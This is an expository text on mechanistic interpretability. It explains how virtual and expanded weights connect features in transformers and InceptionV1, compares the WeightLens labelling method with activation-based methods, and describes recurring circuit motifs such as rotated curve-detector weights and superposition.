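A has the strongest excitatory weight to the target, and C has an equally strong inhibitory weight. On this token, however, the attributions add up to 2.6. If the target fires when the total is above 2, it fires here because of B. Removing B would lower the total to 0.5, while removing A would lower it only to 2.1, which is still enough for the target to fire.

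The weights are correct, but they give the effect per unit of activation, and B is six times as active as A here. If A's activation never exceeds 1, A alone can't make the target fire on any input, even though it has the largest positive weight. C doesn't affect this token, but its weight shows that an activation of 1 would bring the total down to 1.6 and keep the target off, which the attributions leave out.

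Virtual weights also scale with the length of the decoder vector, which is arbitrary, so it helps to divide by that length first. Even then, one feature may have typical activations of 1 and another of 30, so researchers often include activation statistics in the ranking. Weights into different targets are similarly hard to compare, because doubling a target's encoder vector and its threshold doubles all of its incoming weights without changing when it fires.

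### Biases, thresholds and normalisation

Dunefsky and colleagues derive their formula by leaving out the encoder's constant $b_j$ and assuming that the target is active, which lets them ignore the ReLU. The formula shows how much each upstream feature contributes to the pre-activation, but not whether the target fires.

To calculate whether the target fires and how strongly, we also need the constants. Many recent transcoders use JumpReLU, a function that turns any value below a learned threshold $\theta_j$ into zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The target then fires when its inputs add up to more than $\theta_j - b_j$, the effective threshold, where $b_j$ is the target's bias. In the example, the effective threshold of 2 could come from $\theta_j = 2$ with no bias or from an ordinary ReLU with $b_j = -2$. The target fires on the same inputs in both cases, but when they add up to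 2.6, its activation is 2.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. An earlier transcoder also adds the same constant vector to its output on every token, which contributes a fixed amount to the target.

Thresholds also complicate the question of how much one feature contributed. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* distinguishes two answers. The linearised attribution is activation times weight if the target is active, and zero if it isn't. The counterfactual attribution is the actual change in the target's activation when we remove the contribution:

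$$\Delta f_j = f_j - \text{JumpReLU}(h_j - f_i V_{ij})$$

With a JumpReLU threshold of $\theta_j = 2$ and no bias, B's linearised attribution is 2.1, but its counterfactual attribution is 2.6, because removing B switches the target off completely. With an ordinary ReLU and a bias of −2, B's counterfactual attribution is 0.6. The linearised and counterfactual attributions differ most for inhibition. If C has an activation of 1 in the JumpReLU example, the total is 1.6 and the target is off. C's linearised attribution is then zero, although C is the only reason the target is off, while its counterfactual attribution is −2.6. Unlike the linearised attribution, the counterfactual one doesn't split into an activation and a fixed weight, so we have to compute it from data.

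Normalisation also makes the effect of an upstream feature vary between tokens. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each sublayer, so the same upstream activation has less effect when the rest of the stream is large. If the scaling factor on some token were 0.5 instead of 1, the total in the example would be 1.3 and the target would stay off. The same factor applies to every contribution to that target on that token, so it doesn't change their order.

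Researchers usually treat the normalisation factor as a constant. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate it from the length of the vector before and after normalisation, and Ameisen and colleagues freeze it at its value on the prompt. This is only an approximation when the change is large, because removing a big contribution also changes the size of the stream. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights* has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact.

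*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same factorisation with transcoders that keep only the *k* most active features on each input. A feature can therefore receive a large total and still be off because others received more, which the virtual weights don't show. The linear calculation is valid only for the features selected on that input.

### Through an attention head

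So far, both features have been on the same token. To affect a feature on a later token, an upstream feature has to go through attention. An attention head takes the vector at an earlier token, multiplies it by a value matrix $W_V$ that maps it to a smaller space, and then by an output matrix $W_O$ that maps it back to the residual stream. We can combine the two into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The head then multiplies the result by an attention score $\alpha_{ts}$, which measures how much token $t$ attends to token $s$. The attribution is therefore

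$$\alpha_{ts}\; f_i\; (\mathbf{e}_j \cdot W_{OV}\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The part in brackets has the same form as the connection between two directions through a weight matrix. It is the same for every input and describes what the head would pass on if it attended fully to token $s$. For example, a fixed part of 2, an upstream feature activation of 3 and an attention score of 0.1 give a contribution of 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6.

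Calculating $W_{OV}^{\top}\mathbf{e}_j$ first is often convenient. This vector is the direction at the *earlier* token that most increases the target feature's input through this head. We can use it like any other encoder vector, for example by comparing it with the decoder vectors of all earlier features or with the token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues used this method to connect transcoder features in layer 0 of GPT-2 small to features in layer 10 through one head in layer 9.

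Which components can contribute to a feature depends on the model's architecture. In most transformers, the MLP in layer 8 reads the residual stream after the attention heads in layer 8 have added to it, so those heads can contribute to the MLP's features. In the Pythia family of language models, the attention heads and MLP in each layer read the same vector in parallel, so the heads cannot contribute to the features of that layer's MLP.

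Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path from one feature to another. A direct path runs through the residual stream alone and contributes the upstream feature's activation times a fixed virtual weight. A path through one or more attention heads also has a fixed product of matrices, but the attention scores scale it differently on each prompt. An indirect path goes through other features. On a given prompt, they add up the first two kinds to get one number for each pair of features, and treat the indirect paths as chains of these numbers. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of everything that reaches it without going through other features, including contributions from token embeddings and reconstruction errors.

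This calculation takes the attention scores as given, so it describes what a head moves but not why the head attends to a particular token. The scores have their own virtual weights, calculated from the query and key matrices. But each of these weights applies to a pair of inputs, one from each token, and its effect depends on every other score in the context because attention divides a fixed total among the tokens.

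### Expanded weights across several layers

InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so an earlier neuron can reach a distant one only through the layers in between. To connect neuron $a$ to neuron $c$ two layers later, the *Distill* researchers multiply the two weight matrices:

$$U_{ca} = \sum_b W^{(2)}_{cb}\, W^{(1)}_{ba}$$

Each term corresponds to the route through one intermediate neuron $b$, and the sum is an expanded weight. For convolutions, we also have to combine the grids of weights. For example, two successive 3×3 grids give a 5×5 grid of expanded weights.

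The calculation ignores non-linear steps such as ReLU, or replaces them with the closest linear operation. *Visualizing Weights* describes a simple method, which makes these replacements in the network and then takes the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier one. This method doesn't require knowing how the software stores each set of weights. It treats every intermediate neuron as active, whereas a path through transcoder features counts only if the intermediate features are active.

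Researchers often use expanded weights to skip bottleneck layers. InceptionV1 saves computation by squeezing many channels into a few before some of its larger convolutions, and the neurons in these narrow layers are often polysemantic. Multiplying the weights into and out of the bottleneck connects a later neuron directly to the wider layer before the bottleneck, which tends to be easier to interpret.

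Expansion can also reveal a simpler pattern than the adjacent layer does. Neuron 208 in mixed3b detects black and white at the centre of its field of view. The five neurons with the strongest weights to it in the previous layer, mixed3a, contrast black and white with colour. We could reasonably conclude that mixed3b 208 combines several such detectors, but it isn't obvious what the combination achieves. Voss and colleagues expanded the weights back one more layer, to conv2d2, where the eighteen strongest together showed that the neuron detects the absence of colour in the centre.

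An effect like this can be hard to see one layer at a time because it is spread over many routes. Suppose a colour neuron inhibits each of five intermediate detectors with a weight of −0.5, and each detector excites the final neuron with a weight of 0.4. Each route contributes only −0.2, but the expanded weight is their sum, −1.0. Adding up the routes can also hide an effect, since positive and negative contributions cancel.

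Expanded weights become harder to understand when they span many layers. They often form smooth shapes that resemble diagrams of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues suspect that these shapes reflect rich spatial structure, but they don't know how to interpret them.

### When a feature is only carried forward

The virtual weight $\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ can be large even when the model has built nothing new between the two layers. Suppose we train one SAE on the residual stream after layer 7 and another after layer 8, and both find a feature with encoder and decoder vectors of (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weight between them is 1. But the residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers wrote, so if layer 8 added nothing, the second feature would be just as active as the first. The weight shows that the two dictionaries contain the same feature, but not where that feature came from.

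*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) uses this product between residual-stream SAEs to find each feature's ancestors in an earlier layer. This is a reasonable way to match features, but an "ancestor" may just be an earlier copy of the same feature.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found many such copies in GPT-2 small by comparing activations over 10 million tokens. One panic feature continued through layers 0 to 5, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between its activations in each layer and the next. Its automatically generated labels were "panic and anxiety" in layer 0, "the word 'panic'" in layer 2 and "a sense of urgency or crisis" in layer 4. These labels could mislead a reader into thinking that the model was gradually developing the concept.

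How common this is depends on the criterion. When Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.95, over half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. Model size may also matter. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single SAE on all layers of a model and found that features were more often active at several layers in larger models.

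*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) examined a feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that strongly affected the model's answers and had near-duplicates in adjacent layers. Adding the feature's layer-28 decoder vector to the residual stream in earlier layers had a comparably strong effect, as we would expect if the residual stream carries the vector through later layers mostly unchanged.

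*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) separates what a layer adds from what it receives from earlier layers. It uses three SAEs on Pythia-160M: one for the residual stream after layer 7, one for the output of the layer-8 MLP, and one for the residual stream after layer 8. The third SAE encodes the residual stream after layer 8 twice, once unchanged and once with the MLP's output subtracted. If a feature's activation is the same both times, the MLP did not affect it.

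Droste and colleagues then looked for combinations of an inherited feature and an MLP feature that jointly predicted a target feature in layer 8. They tested each combination by removing the MLP feature wherever both were active, and counted an effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. Of 262,735 combinations, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, the decoder vectors of the inherited feature and the MLP feature both had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to the target's.

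This warning applies more to decoder similarity than to virtual weights, because Droste and colleagues compared decoders with each other and not with the target's encoder, which can point in quite a different direction from its decoder. Still, when the MLP feature was highly similar to the target, 70.2% of combinations had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, ranking by this similarity found 68.2% of the strong effects, while ranking by the similarity between the inherited feature and the target found only 13.8%. The second figure is low partly because the test removed only the MLP feature, but it is consistent with the idea that resemblance to an inherited feature is a poor guide to what a layer has built.

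The simplest precaution is to choose upstream features that represent what a layer *adds*, such as transcoder features or features from an SAE trained on MLP outputs. Their contributions can also be summed without double counting. With residual-stream SAEs, the panic feature in layer 3 and its copy in layer 4 describe much of the same vector, so summing their contributions to a target in layer 5 counts the shared part twice.

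Transcoders can still produce long chains of similar features, but for a different reason. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. Each MLP appears to add more of the same information, so the chain shows the signal being amplified, not just stored. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the whole chain with features in layer 1. On a similar prompt, it shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This makes the circuit much easier to read but may misrepresent how the model works. For example, the separate transcoders also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder leaves out this interaction.

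## Choosing and labelling the strongest connections

A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B has 20 layers before it, since numbering starts at 0. If each of those layers has a transcoder with 16,384 features, more than 327,000 virtual weights lead into the feature, before counting tokens and attention heads. Researchers can read only a tiny fraction of these weights, so they need a rule for choosing among them and a way to find out what the chosen upstream features represent.

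### Which connections to keep

The simplest approach is to sort the connections by absolute size and read them in order, starting with the largest. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the *Distill* group generally did this. Deciding how many connections to read is harder.

Suppose a feature has 1,000 incoming weights. Three are large (2.0, −1.8 and 1.0), and the other 997 are all 0.05 in size, about half of them negative. We could stop in several ways:

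- Keep a fixed number. The top 10 contains the three large weights and seven small ones that are no different from the 990 left out. The top 2 leaves out the weight of 1.0.
- Keep everything above a fixed size. A cut-off of 0.5 works here, but it doesn't carry over to other features, whose incoming weights may be on a different scale.
- Keep enough connections to cover a share of the total. The three large weights make up 77% of the sum of squares but only 9% of the sum of absolute values, so we have to decide which total we mean. Even with squares, a target of 75% selects three connections and a target of 80% selects 142.
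- Keep the statistical outliers. The usual measure is the z-score, $z_i = (w_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the incoming weights. The three large weights have z-scores of about 19, −17 and 10, while the small ones are all within half a standard deviation of the mean.

The outlier rule adapts to the scale of the weights and doesn't fix the number of connections in advance, but it fails when a feature has many equally important causes. If 200 of the 1,000 weights were 1 and the rest were 0, the mean would be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. Each of the 200 would have a z-score of 2, so a threshold of 3 would exclude them all.

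All four rules also leave out the long tail of small weights. In the original example, if 60 of the small positive connections had upstream activations of 1 on the same input, together they would contribute 3.0, more than the largest weight would at the same activation. *Visualizing Weights* gives polysemantic neurons as a reason to suspect that something important is hidden among the small weights.

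Real weights often have no such gap between large and small. In the one-layer model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the weights from the token "IN" to the output logits are approximately normally distributed, and the median size is about a third of the largest. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so the study also ranks weights by their measured effect on the output.

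Negative weights are easy to miss if you sort by signed value and look only at what excites the feature. One feature in the same model is strongly active only on newline tokens. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these are misleading because the input from positions through attention offsets them, leaving a roughly constant total. The weight from the newline token itself is far down the list, among the weak positive ones. A list of the top positive weights would omit the strongest negative weights, which come from other whitespace tokens.

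### Labelling the upstream feature

To interpret a strong connection, we need to know what its source represents. *Visualizing Weights* compares this problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to invent names for the values in the registers. In image models, feature visualisation provides a kind of automatic name. It starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a neuron's activation as high as possible. The changes to the noise are there because they raised the activation, so the final image is causal evidence about the neuron.

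However, the picture shows an extreme case, and the neuron may respond to other patterns. Researchers can check for these by generating several pictures together, with an added reward for differences between them. They also look at dataset examples, the real images that activate the neuron most.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the *Distill* series, shows why the examples are useful. It describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. The typical example is a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, but the examples for one of these neurons, mixed3a 136, also include the text of a watermark and the place where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen. "Object boundary" would therefore be an inaccurate label, because the neuron responds to the change in texture whether or not an object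 ends there.

In language models, the equivalents are the tokens with the largest weights to the upstream feature and the texts that activate it most. Researchers often give those texts to another language model and ask it for a short description of the feature. This saves a lot of work, but the description then depends on which texts the dataset contains and on a second model that is also hard to interpret.

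For a convolutional network, we also need to know where the upstream pattern should appear. Researchers draw the grid of weights for each connection beside a picture of the upstream neuron, and put several of these pairs side by side. If two families of related neurons interact, such as curve detectors in successive layers, a table with one grid for every pair of neurons can make any regularity across the families easier to see.

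Feature visualisation works on any direction, not just single neurons. Researchers used this to make the pictures of windows above wheels for the car neuron. Each picture shows what all the weights at one grid position collectively detect. This gives a quick overview but works poorly when a position responds to several very different things.

### Grouping inputs by factorisation

Instead of reading connections one at a time, we can look for groups of upstream neurons whose weights follow the same pattern. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The *Distill* researchers use a one-sided version, in which only one of the smaller tables has to be non-negative:

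$$W_{n,p,a} \approx \sum_{k} S_{n,p,k}\, C_{k,a}, \qquad C_{k,a} \ge 0$$

Here $W_{n,p,a}$ is the weight from upstream neuron $a$ to downstream neuron $n$ at grid position $p$. The channel factor $C_{k,a}$ measures how much neuron $a$ contributes to group $k$, and the spatial factor $S_{n,p,k}$ measures how strongly that group excites or inhibits neuron $n$ at that position. For example, if a neuron contributes 0.5 to one group and nothing to the others, and that group's spatial factor on the right is −0.8, the reconstructed weight there is −0.4.

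With three groups, we can show the spatial factors as the red, green and blue channels of an image. This is a quick check that the weights have some structure, but it doesn't show what they mean. In networks that average over the whole image at the end, for example, the weights in the last few convolutional layers form horizontal bands.

The high-low frequency detectors are the best-known success of this method. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with the strongest weights to one of them, mixed3a 110, either excite it from the left and inhibit it from the right or do the reverse. The other detectors have different spatial arrangements, but their inputs fall into the same two groups of neurons. When researchers applied NMF to the weights of six detectors and visualised the two resulting factors, one showed generic fine texture and the other generic smooth texture. The researchers called these the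 HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency.

They did this for the weights from conv2d2 and again for the expanded weights from conv2d1, one layer further back. These are the five largest neuron contributions to each factor:

| Upstream layer | Factor | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
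| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

It is safest to compare numbers only within a row, because doubling a factor's channel entries and halving its spatial entries leaves the product unchanged. The larger HF numbers therefore don't by themselves mean that high frequency has more influence. Within each row the contributions fall slowly, so no single neuron is a good substitute for the factor, and keeping only the top one or two connections would miss most of each group.

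The spatial factors show how the detectors combine the two groups. The two patterns are nearly opposite, with the HF-factor exciting a detector where the LF-factor inhibits it, and vice versa.

A factor that responds to only one particular texture could also produce a picture of fine texture. To rule this out, the researchers made artificial single-frequency images and varied their frequency and rotation. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, and neither depended much on rotation. The detectors do prefer particular orientations, so this preference must come mostly from the spatial arrangement.

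The weights from conv2d2 181 to the detector mixed3a 70 look like those of the other high-frequency neurons, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Conv2d2 181 already detects a contrast between textures, so we might have expected it to excite mixed3a 70 along a stripe down the middle instead, where the textures meet.

The bottleneck layer between conv2d2 and mixed3a may partly explain why the factors separate so cleanly, because it makes the expanded weights already a product of channel weights and spatial weights, much like the output of NMF. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges this but reports similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, including networks without such a bottleneck. The two groups are therefore unlikely to be only a by-product of InceptionV1's design.

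*Visualizing Weights* lists three drawbacks of the method. The factors can be harder to understand than neurons and can even be polysemantic. For example, for a neuron that detects object boundaries, basic NMF puts detectors for high-to-low and low-to-high transitions into one factor. The factors also don't line up with the activation functions, because the network applies ReLU to each neuron separately, not to a factor's total. Finally, if we factorise the inputs of every neuron separately, we get a different set of factors each time and have to convert them back into neurons to see how the whole network fits together.

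### WeightLens: from outliers to a description

Most of the work so far requires someone to look at pictures or texts. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights* (ICLR 2026), describes transcoder features using the weights alone, apart from a short check at the end. It needs no dataset or other language model.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others, and that such outliers tend to stay relevant to what the feature does across contexts. The virtual weight itself is by definition the same in every context. The second is that if the weights strongly link a token to a feature, and the token reflects what the feature really does, the token should activate the feature in any context or with none.

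WeightLens works through the model from the earliest layer to the latest. For each feature, it does the following:

1. It multiplies the encoder vector by the input embeddings to find tokens that could activate the feature, and the decoder vector by the unembedding to find tokens that the feature promotes. It keeps tokens with a z-score above 4 in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. It calculates the virtual weights from all features in each earlier layer and keeps the features with a z-score above 3. The tokens that describe these upstream features become further candidates.
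3. It runs the model on each candidate input token by itself and discards any that don't activate the feature. The remaining tokens form the description, and WeightLens merges different forms of the same word. It can also add the promoted tokens from step 1, but it has no way to check those.

If the weights were pure noise with a normal distribution, a cut-off of 4 would let through one or two of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, and 4.5 would let through about one of Gemma's 256,000. A cut-off of 3 would let through about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer. Step 2 may therefore produce many false candidates, which makes step 3 essential. Step 3 also limits the input part of the description to causes that excite the feature, so an inhibitory input does not appear even if it is a very strong outlier.

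### Two features for the word "all"

A case study in *Circuit Insights* shows why WeightLens looks at upstream features as well as tokens. Token weights alone would give a useless label for feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature is active on forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and don't activate the feature when the model receives them.

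The upstream features give a much better label. One of the layer-20 feature's strongest connections comes from a layer-18 feature, also numbered 8684, whose strongest token weights include "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens can use these tokens as candidates for the layer-20 feature and then confirm that they activate it.

The researchers compared the weights with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", which shows how much each component contributed on that prompt. The embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to the layer-18 feature, and the next largest contribution was 8.39, from a layer-0 feature. For the layer-20 feature, the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 and the layer-18 feature 8.03. The strong connections from layer 18 and from another feature in layer 16 appeared in both the weights and the graph.

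The embedding therefore contributed slightly more than the layer-18 feature did to the layer-20 feature, even though "all" isn't among the tokens with the strongest weights to it. "Penh" may have a larger weight, but it isn't in the prompt. Such a graph can also include contributions through attention heads, which the direct token weight leaves out. Someone reading the weights would find the upstream feature but could easily miss the direct contribution from "all".

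The case study only weakly supports the assumption that outliers generalise. It covers one prompt, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the same connections will appear in every context containing "all".

### How WeightLens compares with activation-based methods

WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was high in the early layers, dropped sharply in the middle and partly recovered later. GPT-2 had no such drop. The researchers suggest this is because Llama and Gemma encode word order with rotary position embeddings, which add further non-linear steps. That's possible, but the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

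To find out how good the descriptions are, the researchers scored about 250 features per layer in ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. They compared WeightLens with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, and with MaxAct*, a method that asks a language model to describe a feature from 15 of its 1,000 strongest examples. The scores run from 0 to 1:

- Clarity measures whether the feature is more active on new texts that a language model writes to fit the description than on ordinary text.
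- Responsiveness measures whether, in ordinary text, the feature is more active on passages that a language model judges to fit the description.
- Purity measures whether the feature is active *only* on such passages.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

The table gives the first three scores for five of the layers, with the average over all ten.

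| Score | Method | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | WeightLens | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| | Neuronpedia | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| | MaxAct* | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | WeightLens | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| | Neuronpedia | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
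| | MaxAct* | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Purity | WeightLens | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| | Neuronpedia | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| | MaxAct* | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity in all ten layers. Its advantage in responsiveness was smaller and appeared only from layer 12 onwards. It had the lowest purity in every layer, which suggests that its descriptions leave out some of what activates the feature. No method scored above 0.15 on faithfulness. The researchers think this is because similar information is spread over many transcoder features, so changing one of them rarely has much effect on the output.

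I would read less into the clarity gap than its size suggests. WeightLens keeps only tokens that have already activated the feature in a test, and clarity measures whether texts based on those tokens activate it. *Circuit Insights* also limits its claim to features that depend on particular tokens, so the scores don't show that weights are better than examples for features in general. Still, it is impressive that a few matrix products and a check on single tokens do about as well as descriptions from a language model with access to a large dataset.

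Asking a language model to tidy up the descriptions made little difference. Adding the promoted tokens lowered clarity in all ten layers, probably because many of those tokens are noise.

### Where WeightLens fails

Feature 199 in layer 21 is active mainly on mentions of insects that live on plants, especially larvae. Its strongest upstream connections include a feature for questions and FAQ-like text, and others that mix related and unrelated tokens. The outlier rule keeps all of these. The check on single tokens helps to remove them. Without it, the errors would spread, because features in later layers take their candidates from these descriptions.

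The same check can also remove good evidence. Feature 9607 in layer 3 is active on Python code that draws plots. One of its strong upstream connections comes from a layer-2 feature for tokens such as "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense. Neither token activates the layer-3 feature by itself, so WeightLens rejects both. It keeps "receptor", which has a strong direct weight and activates the feature. "Receptor" is a correct label, since the word also appears in many of the feature's strongest examples, but the description leaves out plotting.

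Features that depend on context are a more general problem, and *Circuit Insights* has a separate method for them, CircuitLens, which uses activations. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B contains many such features. Few features there pass the single-token check, even though only about six are active on a typical token, which might suggest simple meanings. Activation-based descriptions also score worse on the features that WeightLens can't describe, so switching to examples doesn't fully solve the problem.

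## Comparing the connections with known circuit motifs

A list of strong connections is easier to interpret if researchers have already seen the same arrangement in other circuits. A recurring arrangement is called a circuit motif. Olah and colleagues took the term from systems biology, where it refers to patterns that recur in gene-regulation networks and in the wiring of biological neurons.

A match with a known motif suggests what the unread connections should look like. Suppose ten curve detectors in one layer connect to ten in the next through 100 grids of weights, and the orientations in each layer are evenly spaced around the circle. If grids for pairs with the same relative angle are rotated copies of each other, ten grids, one for each relative angle, are enough to predict the other 90. Reading those 90 then tests whether the match is right.

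### Rotated weights: the curve detectors

Equivariance is the motif in which several neurons detect transformed copies of the same pattern, so that transforming the image has the same effect as swapping the neurons. Its signature is that the weights transform too. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that pairs of neurons with the same relative orientation have roughly the same weights. For a convolution, we can write this as

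$$W_{T(a)\to T(b)}(Tp) \approx W_{a\to b}(p)$$

where $a$ is an upstream neuron, $b$ is a downstream one, $p$ is a position in the grid and $T$ is a rotation. $T(a)$ is the neuron that detects $a$'s pattern after the rotation.

The best-studied example is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b that detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights from one of these early curve detectors to a mixed3b detector with the same orientation form an arc in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. An early detector with a slightly different orientation often has larger weights towards the end of the arc that it fits better. Early detectors for the opposite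 orientation have negative weights all along the arc. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that the early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, and called these responses echoes. The inhibition from opposing curves may also explain why the mixed3b detectors have no echoes. Suppose an opposing curve activates the matching early detector at 0.2 and the opposing one at 1, and their weights to the mixed3b detector are 1 and −0.5. The total is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero.

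In simpler cases only one side rotates. For the high-low frequency detectors in the previous section, the grid rotates from one detector to the next while the inputs stay the same. In other cases the grid rotates from one input to the next while the output stays the same, as when detectors for a green-purple contrast at many orientations feed a neuron that detects green in the centre and purple around it. Rotated families are common in the early layers, and left-right mirrored pairs become more common in the middle of the network.

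Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) partly explain this motif mathematically in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They proved that if a network's overall function respects a symmetry, each of its layers must do so too, apart from inactive neurons. The proof assumes that the weights are identifiable, which roughly means that any other weights giving the same function differ only by a harmless change such as reordering the neurons. To illustrate the result, they trained small networks on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs, and penalised them for treating mirrored images differently. With Tanh activations, the first layer encoded the symmetry through symmetric filters and filters that had a mirrored copy, sometimes with the sign reversed. In a network with eight attention heads, two swapped attention patterns when the image was mirrored.

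The theorem doesn't yet cover InceptionV1, because identifiability is an open problem for deep ReLU networks, but it still suggests how much to infer from the motif. Rotated weights are good evidence that two neurons do the same thing at different orientations. However, a symmetric network would have rotated weights whatever the neurons detected, so the label "curve" needs separate evidence.

### Two cases joined: left-facing and right-facing dogs

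A dog's head looks different from the left and from the right, but a classifier must give the same answer for both. InceptionV1 keeps the two cases separate for three layers and then joins them. Olah and colleagues call this motif "unioning over cases".

The pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads are mirror images. At each step, neurons in one pathway receive positive weights from that pathway and negative weights from the other. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Some neurons receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Their positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so left-facing and right-facing snouts end up at the same point.

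A small calculation shows what the mutual inhibition does. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let the circuit compute

$$\text{ReLU}(l-r) + \text{ReLU}(r-l)$$

If only one of $l$ and $r$ is 1, the result is 1. If both are 1, the result is 0, whereas adding them would give 2. The circuit behaves a little like an exclusive "or". The inhibition in the network is less complete, but it should still make a jumble of dog parts activate the feature less than a head that clearly faces one way.

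A union is recognizable by positive weights from several versions of one thing to a single target, and it doesn't require inhibition. In the second layer of InceptionV1, for example, some neurons detect edges regardless of which side is darker just by adding up detectors for the two opposite contrasts.

The dog-head account leaves out some connections. Eyes, fur and snouts also affect the later head detectors without passing through either pathway. When Olah and colleagues published the circuit, they had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

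### One feature spread over unrelated neurons: cars among dogs

The car neuron in mixed4c has incoming weights that are easy to interpret, with windows above and wheels below, but it excites several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This pattern is characteristic of superposition in the weights, where a feature with its own neuron has positive weights to several neurons whose other strong inputs are unrelated to it.

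Spreading the feature saves neurons as long as later layers can still tell cars from dogs. Suppose one neuron is active for floppy ears or cars and another for snouts or cars, with an activation of 1 in each case. A later neuron could recover the car by adding the two and subtracting 1:

$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a floppy ear alone gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A dog with both a floppy ear and a visible snout also gives 1, so it is wrongly detected as a car. The network would therefore work better if it spread the car feature across detectors for dog features that rarely occur together, or if it added negative weights from other dog detectors.

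Olah and colleagues infer that polysemantic neurons are, in some sense, deliberate, because the network builds a pure car neuron in mixed4c before mixing its output with other features. That neuron shows that the network can detect cars without also detecting dogs, so I find the argument that the mixing isn't accidental convincing. It doesn't show that later layers recover the car feature, which would require reading the weights downstream.

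### Negative weights that make a feature more specific

Gabriel Goh discovered the first motif that the *Distill* group identified, the use of negative weights for specialisation. A broad upstream feature excites the target, and features for similar things inhibit it, so the target responds to a narrower range of inputs than the broad feature does.

Many colour detectors in InceptionV1 respond to one hue in the centre of their field of view and the opposing hue around it. The example detectors in Olah and colleagues' article on equivariance receive positive weights from earlier detectors for the same hue and tend to receive negative weights from those for slightly different hues. Weights from detectors for very different hues are close to zero.

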